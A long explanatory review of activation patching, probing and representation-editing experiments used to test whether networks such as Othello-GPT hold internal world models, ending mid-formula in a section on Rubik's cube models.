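# Activation patching as evidence for internal world models in neural networks

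## World models, probes and activation patching

Activation patching is a family of methods for finding out what the numbers inside a neural network do. A researcher changes some of those numbers while the network runs and compares the new output with the original. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Since 2022, one of their best-known uses has been to test whether a network that learned only to continue sequences also has a world model, meaning that it internally computes the state of whatever the sequences describe.

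Suppose a network learns from transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. It receives only strings of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learns to predict legal moves. It may have absorbed a long list of correlations between moves, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) call "surface statistics" in *Emergent World Representations*. Or it may work out which squares hold which discs and derive the legal moves from that. Good predictions are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internal workings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet it seems unhelpful to say that such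 a table has a model of the game.

### Activations and the residual stream

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), combines its entries using weights set during training, and passes on a new vector. An activation is the vector at one layer and one input position during one run. The weights are the same for every game, so anything the network computes about a particular game must be in its activations.

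Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer breaks its input into tokens (words or pieces of words; in the Othello case, single moves) and keeps a separate vector for each token. Its layers add to that vector instead of replacing it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the update as

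xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(xₗ₋₁)

where xₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is whatever layer l computes. That computation has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. At the end it equals the token's starting vector plus the contributions of all the layers, and a last matrix turns it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

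Because each layer only adds to the vectors, information added by an early layer can persist for many layers, and a researcher can look for the board at several depths. This also makes interventions harder. If someone alters the last token's vector at one layer, the earlier tokens' vectors still carry the original information, and attention in later layers can bring it back. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore altered the last token's vector again at each successive layer, which worked better than altering it at only one.

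### What a successful probe leaves open

The usual way to look for the board is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and outputs a fact about the world. For the square E6, one runs the network on many games, saves the activation at a chosen layer, labels each with the true content of E6, and fits

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here W is a matrix with one row per possible answer (black, white, empty), and softmax converts the three scores into probabilities. This is a linear probe. Some studies use a slightly larger probe with a hidden layer. The probe has to be small because a powerful classifier could itself work out the board from the list of moves, and we would then learn little about the network from its accuracy. Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because some information about the input remains even after random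 processing.

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and it produced a large catalogue of information that activations contain. But a network may not use all of that information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of an activation that encodes the board state in one half, while every later layer uses only the other half. A probe trained on the whole vector would find the board state, even though it had no influence on the output. They add that this is not far-fetched, because in a space with enough dimensions, some linear map will usually pick out some simple aspect of the world, whether or not anything downstream depends on it.

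Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether the tokens from which a probe can read a count are the ones that affect the network's answer. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, which it did without error. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the token of any single object with over 90% accuracy. Yet when they copied such a token's activation from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image, the answer stayed at one. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the object tokens, but copying one of those tokens changed the answer from one to two. The network takes its answer from a separate token. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that this token collects the count from the object tokens in the middle layers and no longer draws on them by the last layers, so the count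 that probes find in the object tokens there would be a leftover.

Language models show even more plainly that a probe can recover information that does not determine the output. In one task of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer from about fifty candidates in 74% of the trials where the model had just answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The study used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of a large set) to break the probe's direction down into features. Deleting features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped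 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the influential features.

### Three ways to intervene

The most literal intervention is the patch, which copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". One first runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then one runs it on the Colosseum prompt, and at the chosen layer and position performs the replacement

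x_base ← x_source

where the base run is the one that receives the activation and the source run the one that supplies it. If the scores now move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried something about the landmark. The choice of source decides what the test is about. Copying from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would vary the language and hold the landmark fixed.

Van Duijn and colleagues give a common measure of the result, for the case where a patch from a "clean" run is supposed to repair a "corrupted" one:

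effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

P is the probability of the target answer. If P is 0.05 in the corrupted run, 0.85 in the clean run and 0.65 after the patch, the effect is (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.75. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting one changes nothing, even though the network may have been using it. If the answer requires both components, restoring only one also changes nothing.

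An edit, by contrast, needs no second run. It shifts the activation by a computed amount:

x′ = x + αv

The vector v is a direction in activation space, usually one of the rows of a linear probe's matrix W, and α sets how far to push. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used this form on the Othello network to change whose disc sits on a square. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had earlier used a more roundabout version. They wrote down the board B′ they wanted, measured by a loss function L how far the probe's reading was from it, and moved the activation downhill:

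x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

repeating the step several times. The two versions are close relatives. For a linear probe with the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative works out as Wᵀ(p − t), with p the probe's current probabilities and t the desired ones, so every step is again a shift along the probe's own directions. The difference is that the steps shrink as the probe's reading approaches the target, while a fixed addition takes no notice of where the activation started. With a nonlinear probe, as in the original study, the direction itself depends on the activation.

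Most world-model experiments use probe-based edits of this sort because patching needs a second input that may not exist. Flipping one disc by patching requires another game whose position differs in that disc and in as little else as possible. For some of the boards that Li, Hopkins and colleagues wanted to test, no such game exists, because no legal sequence of moves leads to them. A probe-based edit can target any board, but x + αv is not guaranteed to resemble an activation the network produces on real inputs.

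The interchange intervention on a subspace starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm. One proposes that the network computes certain intermediate variables, looks for the part of the activation that holds one of them, and swaps only that part between runs. The part need not be a set of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for it among all rotations of the activation space. In the notation of matrices, close to that of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, the swap is

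x′ = R⁻¹[(I − D) R x_base + D R x_source]

R rotates the activation into new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates assigned to the variable, and I is the identity matrix. The patch rotates both activations, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. R and D together form the alignment map, which specifies the part of the activation that stands for each variable.

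A toy network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. It has two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b, which is the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that stores a and b separately would output True once a is copied from the source. Copying neuron h₁ instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False, which would wrongly suggest that it does not store a. If the hidden vectors are rotated back before the first coordinate is copied, and the result is then rotated forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs True, as the algorithm predicts.

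Nobody knows the right rotation R for a real network beforehand, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while keeping the network's own weights frozen. It trains R to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's answers after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs on which they match, so it is always specific to a network and a proposed algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes four objects w, x, y, z and reports whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. For the algorithm that computes both equalities first, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first hidden layer, where a search over groups of single neurons reached at most 0.60. For a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of w, accuracy stayed near 0.5, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer.

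Researchers use the term "activation patching" inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention as other names for it, but their own advice is mainly about copied activations. Grant and colleagues treat DAS as a form of activation patching, and also apply the term to experiments that edit an activation by multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15. So when a paper reports that "activation patching" confirmed a world model, the first thing to check is where the new activation came from.

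### A definition of a world model

The term "world model" is used just as loosely. In reinforcement learning, it usually means something that predicts what happens next. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a world model as predicting the state that results from a given state and action. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa's criterion is a stable yet flexible framework that lets a system reason in unfamiliar conditions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately use a less demanding definition that covers only the representation of a state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

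Call the world W; in the running example it is an Othello game in progress. An observation function o turns the world into the network's input (someone writes down the moves). Cut the network at some layer, so that f₁ is the part that takes the input to the activations Z, and f₂ the part that takes Z to the output. Then Z contains a world model M if there are functions φ₁ and g such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ o

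where ∘ means that one applies the right-hand function first. On the left, φ₁ goes straight from the game to a simplified description of it, such as the contents of the 64 squares. On the right is the route through the network: write down the moves, run the early layers, and apply g, which in practice is a probe. The equation demands that both routes arrive at the same board.

This condition alone is too weak. If g may be any function, it could compute the model itself, and almost any activations would count as containing a model of almost anything. So g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions for g and descriptions a person can understand for φ₁. Two further conditions exclude models that follow trivially from the data or the task.

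The world model must be learned, which means that no equally simple function recovers M from the raw input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves, because a disc never leaves the board once placed, so a linear probe that reads occupancy has found nothing the network had to learn. Disc colour does meet the condition, since it depends on all the later flips and is in general not a linear function of the moves. Simple statistics of which words occur together already contain rough linear maps of geography, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want more work before anyone concludes from linear probes that language models have learned a map of the earth.

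It must also be emergent, meaning that no simple function recovers M from the output. A network trained to report the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment in its late layers because the task requires it.

Neither condition connects M to what the network does with it. For that the definition adds a causal clause. Pick some aspect A of the output, such as which moves the network ranks as legal, and let q be the function that reads A off the output. M is a causal world model if some function φ₂ satisfies

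q ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

so that the modelled state alone predicts that aspect. If it predicts the entire output, the model is causally complete, which the authors consider feasible for synthetic tasks and unlikely for a system like ChatGPT. All of these are equations that real networks satisfy approximately, and a partial fit leaves room for a network that mixes a world model with assorted heuristics.

Probing needs interventions because the causal clause holds almost automatically on ordinary inputs. If the probe reads the board correctly and the network predicts legal moves correctly, then the rules of Othello serve as φ₂, and the equation holds for every real game, even if the network's later layers don't use the encoded board. A meaningful test of the clause requires activation patterns that no real game produces, such as the activation from one game with one disc changed, and Li, Viégas and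 Wattenberg recommend testing it on those.

### Encoding, use and coherence

If an intervention changes the output in the way the altered state requires, the result can be evidence for claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim about a world model is that the network's activations encode the state. A good probe with a good baseline is enough to support this, but it doesn't show what the network does with that information.

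A stronger claim is that the network uses the encoded state to produce its answers on unaltered inputs. Successful edits are the main evidence for this, and they are much better evidence than any probe accuracy. However, they do not establish the claim, because they show only that the network responds when someone changes the state. That response could depend on a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, or the network could normally use the encoded state only in part and reach the same answer in another way.

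The strongest claim is that the encoded facts form a coherent state with correct transitions, which could be used to answer many questions. After an edit to the encoded board, the next move should flip the discs it would flip on the edited board, and the move after that should start from the resulting position. This is closer to what *Agentic World Modeling* and Vafa mean by "world model". The standard experiment changes a disc and checks only the predictions for the next move, so a network could pass even if its later predictions reverted to those for the original game.

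A widely read response to the Othello work shows how easily evidence that a network encodes a position is confused with evidence that it uses the position or has learned the rules. In August 2023 Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch (2023), that the study was "a compelling demonstration that LLMs [large language models] build world models". Ng concluded that the study had convincingly shown that the network had discovered an 8×8 board and a specific set of rules behind the moves. As evidence, Ng cited the finding that the network's activations appeared to capture the current position and the available legal moves. This is evidence of encoding. The letter does not mention the study's interventions, which bear on use. Reading a position with a probe also does not show that the network has learned the rules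 for flipping discs, which, if the network has them, lie in the computation that turns one position into the next. Ng claimed only that LLMs understand the world "to some extent", and treated the meaning of "understand" as a matter of philosophy because there is no agreed test for it. Ng's case for models trained on human text rests on separate grounds, such as their ability to follow instructions in languages they were not fine-tuned on.

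Kenneth Li, the study's first author, had made a narrower claim in the essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). Li compares the network to a crow that listens to Othello games through a window, lays out the position in birdseed, and calls out different moves when someone rearranges the seeds. Li concludes that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control, but declines to say whether it understands anything.

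Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, returns to Ng's letter and asks which capacities the evidence supports. Wu accepts that the interventions show "an acquired board-state representation with a demonstrated role in prediction", and that this can be called a world model. But Wu argues that they don't show that the trained network could work out another game's rules from examples, or keep a new representation once it had formed one. To support this, Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same route-finding procedure. Both give the same answers to every question about that map, so those questions can't distinguish them. Yet when given complete reports about a different network of paths, one system draws a new map and the other keeps the old one.

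That reading is narrower than the one Ng's letter invites, but it may still be generous on one point. Wu treats the Othello result as an achievement that warrants inference throughout a domain, including untried cases. This is justified for the imaginary map users because their route-finding procedure is known and can be proved to find the shortest path on any accurate map. Edits to single discs provide no such guarantee. They show how often the predictions were right for the sampled positions, but they don't identify the procedure involved.

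## Editing the board state inside Othello-playing models

Most later work on editing world models copies, refines or criticises a 2022 experiment in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed single discs in a network's encoding of the Othello board. Within about a year, other researchers had repeated the edit with much simpler tools and begun to find cases where it fails.

### The game and the network

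Othello starts with four discs in the centre of the board, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs then change colour. Black can open with E3, for example, because this traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sum up the conditions for a legal move as an empty square, a trapped disc and the right player's turn. A player who cannot trap a disc misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Deriving the board from a list of moves takes some work because a disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move several squares away.

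The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and its activations are vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A second network, trained on championship games, made illegal top predictions 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability given to illegal moves, on a network also trained on random games. This total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

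Memorised games can't explain this accuracy. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, because Black has four possible opening moves, but the network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer, but still about 26% on the random network. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly, and they used the nonlinear probe to edit the encoded board.

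### Changing one disc by gradient descent

Suppose the probe classifies the disc on E6 as white and the experimenter wants it to be black. The experimenter adjusts the last token's activation after the fourth layer by gradient descent on the probe's loss until the probe classifies the disc as black. The fifth layer then runs on the altered activation, and the experimenter adjusts its output in the same way, using the fifth layer's probe. This continues through the eighth layer, so one edit consists of five adjustments. Starting at the fourth layer gave the best results in the main experiment, but in an appendix, Li, Hopkins and colleagues name the fifth layer as the best start and report a somewhat higher error from there.

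The adjustment had to be repeated because the network undid a single one almost at once. In one example, the disc on C4 was flipped after the fifth layer, but the probe on the sixth layer read the original colour again. The new colour persisted after further adjustments at later layers.

Gradient descent could also change unintended squares, since one vector encodes all 64. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tried penalizing changes in the probe's reading of the other squares, but this did not clearly help.

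They also used the edit to find out which discs a prediction depends on, by changing each square in turn and recording how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. When a move would flip several discs in a row, only the disc next to the new one had an effect, as the rules imply. If that disc changes colour, the move no longer traps anything along that line, but if a disc further along changes, it closes the line sooner and the move stays legal. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce such a detailed pattern. In the network trained on championship games, many squares affected each prediction. This is reasonable for a network that learned from strategic play, but it makes the edits harder to check.

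### What the error score counts

Each case in the systematic test specified a partial game, a square and the new content of that square. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the edited board. If there are N legal moves, the score counts the illegal moves among the network's N top-ranked moves after the edit (false positives) and the legal moves missing from those N (false negatives).

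These two counts are always equal. If h of the network's N moves are legal, then N − h are false positives. There are also N legal moves in total, so N − h of them are missing. The error is therefore

error = (N − h) + (N − h) = 2(N − h)

and each wrong move counts twice.

In the opening position, Black's legal moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. Changing D5 from white to black makes C5 and D6 illegal, because both relied on trapping D5. It also makes F3 legal, because the white disc on E4 now lies between F3 and a black disc on D5. The edited board therefore has three legal moves, E3, F3 and F4, so N is 3. If an unedited network rated the four original moves equally, its top three would be an arbitrary three of those four. Leaving out C5 or D6 would give one illegal move and one missed legal move, for an error of 2. Leaving out E3 or F4 would give two of each, for an error of 4. The average error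 is 3, even though the network plays correctly on the original board.

That average is close to the no-edit baselines in the real experiment, which were 2.68 errors for 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach and 2.59 for 1,000 that it cannot reach. Each wrong move counts as two errors, so the baselines amount to about 1.3 wrong moves per board, and a typical edit requires only a small change in the output. After the edit, the average fell to 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Since any board with a mistake has at least two errors, the edited network must have ranked the moves perfectly on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

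The score has limitations. For example, it gives the network the correct number of moves, N, and ignores the probabilities the network assigns to them. But random damage to the network would be very unlikely to reduce the error from 1.3 wrong moves to 0.06, because the correct moves depend on the other discs on the board.

### Boards that no game can reach

The unreachable boards produced fewer errors, which is odd because Li, Hopkins and colleagues had included them as the more stringent test, describing them as "by definition far from anything encountered in the training distribution". Part of the gap may arise because the two sets contain different boards and the unreachable ones have a slightly lower baseline. A more interesting possibility is that unreachable boards are not especially difficult.

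The edited opening position above is unreachable, because the only reachable board with four discs is the starting position, which has two of each colour. But the line that makes F3 legal, an empty square followed by a white disc and a black one, occurs in many ordinary games. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run through its square, so if later layers check those lines, they can handle an impossible board as easily as a possible one. Every board in the test is also only one disc away from a real position. The unreachable boards do rule out the possibility that the network recalls legal moves for whole positions it met in training.

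Whether a board is reachable and whether an activation is natural are separate matters, so edits that target unreachable boards do not show that the network tolerates off-distribution activations. An edit can target a reachable board and still produce an activation that no game would. Gradient descent changes the activation until the probe's output matches the intended disc, and leaves everything else the activation encodes as it was. For example, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. After an edit to one of those discs, the activation may encode a new board along with flips that contradict it. Conversely, an activation that encodes an unreachable board could lie very close to natural ones. Determining whether edited activations are natural requires comparing them with unedited ones.

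### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda challenged the nonlinear part of the result. Nanda distrusted the use of gradient descent to make the edits, because such a powerful method can easily push a network far from its normal way of working. If researchers understood the encoding, he argued, simpler tools should be enough to change it. He still considered the original edits strong evidence that the probe had found something the network uses.

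On odd-numbered moves, a neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. This was a clue that the network might encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour.

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when sc = +1. If the activation stores sc along some direction, recovering c requires multiplying by s, which changes sign nearly every move. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply two features together, but a linear probe cannot. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas they had never exceeded about 75% with the black-and-white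 labels.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues were wrong about the form of the encoding, even though their edits worked almost perfectly. A successful edit is good evidence that an intervention reaches information the network uses, but it doesn't confirm the probe's description of how the network stores it.

In the post, Nanda edited the residual stream once, usually after layer 4, by reversing its component along the probe's direction and sometimes scaling it up. This worked in a handful of examples, though some needed a different layer or strength, and the newly legal moves still had lower probabilities than the other legal moves. In an unedited game, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2 (roughly 14%) and illegal ones about −11. An edit might raise a newly legal move only to −4, or about 2%. Under the top-N score, such an edit would still count as a complete success if every illegal move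 ranked lower.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then ran the experiment systematically, adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. The table compares the errors from these edits with those from the gradient edits. The last column shows half of each error, which is the number of wrong moves per board.

| Edit | Source | Error after edit | No-edit baseline | Wrong moves per board, after and before |
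|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board, gradient | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 0.12 | 2.68 | 0.06 and 1.34 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board, gradient | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 0.06 | 2.59 | 0.03 and 1.30 |
| Flip a disc, linear | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | 0.10 | 2.723 | 0.05 and 1.36 |
| Erase a disc, linear | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | 0.02 | 2.73 | 0.01 and 1.37 |
| Linear edit after move 30 | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | 0.112 | 1.988 | 0.06 and 0.99 |
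| Subtract the "flipped" direction | Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg | 0.486 | 1.686 | 0.24 and 0.84 |

The best score, 0.02, was for erasing a disc, but this is the least impressive edit because occupancy fails the "learned" condition for a world model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the "empty" direction points almost opposite to the first layer's signal that someone has played the square. Disc colour is the harder case, and linear edits to it worked about as well as gradient edits. The low error after move 30 is harder to interpret, because late in the game the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

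For the "flipped" test, the researchers chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the direction for "this disc has just flipped". If the network uses that feature, its predictions should change as though the disc had kept its old colour. The edit removed about 71% of the error, compared with 96% for the colour edits. The cause of the effect is also less clear. A disc that the opponent has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so the "flipped" direction may overlap with the "yours" direction. Part of the effect could then come from changing the disc's colour in the network's representation.

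The most recent repetition, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), also edits several squares at once. It reports errors near zero on 1,000 samples, even for these combined edits. It counts every move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so a false positive no longer implies a false negative. It also tries all combinations of ten edit strengths separately for each sample. If the reported figure uses the best combination for each sample, it shows that nearly every board has some combination that works, which is easier to achieve than finding one that works for all boards.

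### The dispute over editing many layers

All the scores in the table come from edits at several layers, including the last. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which itself edits all eight layers, cautions that this "may over-intervene". The concern is clearest at the last layer, where only the final matrix U remains, so adding αv changes the move scores by αUv without any further computation on the board. Such an edit might raise the scores of the right moves directly, and the result would then look like evidence that the network had worked out legal moves from a new board.

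This cannot be the whole explanation for the linear edits. The direction v for "E6 is mine" is the same in every game, so at the final layer it raises and lowers the scores of the same moves every time. But which moves become legal depends on the other discs. A fixed push could match the most common consequences of owning E6 but could not adapt to a thousand different positions. This argument is weaker for the gradient edits, because their direction depends on the current activation.

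When Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board but the network's predictions did not change to match it. They suggest that too little computation remained for the network to use the change. Starting the edits too early also worked poorly, because the first layers have no reliable board to edit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) is consistent with these results, since the neurons it links to the trapping rule lie mostly in layers 5 and 6.

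Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, took a partial game with two possible next moves, let the network process one of them, and edited the activation at one layer at a time to encode the board that the other move would have produced. They judged each edit by comparing the resulting scores with those the network gives when the other move is actually played. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two layers, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate, about the same as in the other layers.

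Hazineh and colleagues also tested a network with only one layer. A linear probe could read the board from it, but edits did not change its predictions in the expected way, so the researchers concluded that the network does not use the board. That conclusion seems too strong. Only the final matrix comes after the network's single layer, so an edit at that point would probably fail for the same reason as an edit after the eighth layer of the larger network. The network could still use the board within the layer, where the feed-forward part works on what attention has collected.

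In an appendix to their 2025 paper on defining world models, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg defend the practice of editing several layers. Their definition cuts the network at a single layer, and a complete cut includes every token's vector, while the original experiment changed only the last token's vector. They point out that even a single edit had some effect, and treat the repeated edit as a group of interventions, each at a different cut. They also compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write parts of the board while others read them. Changing the board may therefore require edits at several layers, even if one layer may be enough to read it.

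This is a good explanation of why repeated edits work better, and it matches the C4 example, where the next layer restored the original disc. But repeating the edit also makes the results less specific. It holds in place an altered disc that the network would otherwise restore, so its success doesn't show which layer used that disc to produce the new moves. Changing every token's vector at one layer would be a cleaner test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention such an edit but leave it for others to invent.

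Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg likewise found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest either that information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream or that later layers counteract the edit, as some language models compensate when an experimenter disables one of their components. The single-layer edits in Nanda's post did change the predictions, but they were a few hand-tuned examples and left the new moves weaker than the old ones. Together with the middle-layer results from Hazineh and colleagues, these examples suggest that late edits are not needed to change the predictions in the right direction, but that the very low errors in the table probably depend on repeating the edit across layers.

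### Spillover, whole boards and a failed edit

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network on five million games and tested the limits of linear edits. Some single-layer edits worked very well. For example, when Baldwin flipped two discs after layer 4, the network assigned almost no probability to the newly illegal moves and equal probability to the newly legal ones.

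Another edit changed more than Baldwin intended. Turning the disc on A1 from white to black should have made no difference to the legal moves in that position, but the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. According to the probe, the edit had also turned B2 black. When one adds αv_A1 to an activation, the reading for B2 changes by

α(v_B2 · v_A1)

which is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Neighbouring squares tend to have similar directions, so edits spill over between them. The network's predictions did match the board as the probe now read it, so in a sense the edit had worked, but on the wrong board. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap belongs to the network's own encoding or whether the probe had picked up a correlation in the games, where the content of B2 is a weak guide to the content of A1.

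Small spillovers add up, which makes it impractical to flip ten or more discs one by one. Baldwin instead replaced the entire activation. The probe is a matrix W that turns 512 numbers into 192 readings, three for each square. For a desired set of readings t, its pseudo-inverse W⁺ gives an activation that comes as close as possible to producing them:

x′ = W⁺t

The overwrite replaces the whole activation at that token. The new vector lies within the at most 192 dimensions that the probe reads, so anything the network had stored in the other 320 or more is lost. When the overwrite happened in a middle layer, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, although Baldwin had expected the output to be incoherent.

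Baldwin tested about 28,000 such overwrites, each time inserting the board from one game into a run on another, and measured how much probability went to illegal moves. Layers 4 and 5 gave the best results. After an earlier overwrite, the board mostly reverted to the real one, and after a later one, the activation lacked other information the network needed to work out the moves. Because the method deletes so much, it supports a stronger claim than a single flip does, namely that in the middle layers the board alone is enough for the last token to produce roughly correct moves. The probabilities were not perfect, however, and Baldwin chose the target readings t by averaging over typical positions, which the report describes as the least rigorous part of the method.

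Baldwin also edited the network's representation of whose turn it is, which can't be worked out just by counting moves because players sometimes miss a turn. Changing this feature after layer 1 did not immediately change the network's representation of the board. Over the following layers, the network built a different board, with colours that mostly matched the new turn order, and predicted moves to suit. The new board contained some mistakes, and the edit usually failed in the first few moves of a game. Still, this is a different kind of evidence from flipping a disc, because the edit changed the board indirectly, through a feature the network uses to compute it.

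For the last experiment, Baldwin added a feature to the data. In a new set of games, each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time. A network trained on these games learned to predict the preference, and a probe could identify the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% even on the original network, which had never trained on such players, because discs pile up near the favoured corner and the board state alone is usually enough to identify it.

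Edits to this "player type" mostly failed, even though the probe that supplied the direction for them was 99% accurate. With careful tuning and repeated edits over several layers, Baldwin could make a move near the new corner rank first, but the originally preferred move remained more likely than the other legal moves. No setting reversed a preference from the top left to the bottom right, and stronger edits made the network rate all moves about equally, whether legal or not. The edits also disrupted the board reading for a few layers before it recovered. Baldwin attributes the failure to entanglement, meaning that the network or the probe does not separate the player's preference from the position of the discs. Alternatively, the network may have no separate variable for player type that later layers use, and may infer the preference from earlier moves when needed.

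## Intervention experiments on puzzles, mazes and chess engines

Most of the Othello edits changed one disc and checked which moves became legal. Researchers have since run similar experiments on other tasks. Some replaced the whole encoded state instead of one part of it, some copied activations from a real run, and some tested whether the network's next move was good, not just legal. In several of these tests the network receives the state as input, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the network can work out the state from a list of moves.

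### Replacing the state of a puzzle

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained eight-layer transformers to solve the 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, which can be solved from any position in at most 11 moves. The input lists the colours of the cube's 24 squares and then the moves made so far, and the network predicts the next move of an optimal solution. It isn't given the colours that result from each move, so after the first move it would have to compute them itself.

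They compared three kinds of training. One network learned only to predict moves. Another first learned to predict the cube's colours after random moves, and a third learned both tasks together. To find out how much each network relies on its encoded cube, they edited the activation to replace the real cube S with another cube T, equally far from being solved. For each square i, a linear probe supplies a direction vᵢ for its colour in S and a direction uᵢ for its colour in T. The edit is

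x′ = x − Σᵢ vᵢ(vᵢ · x)/‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

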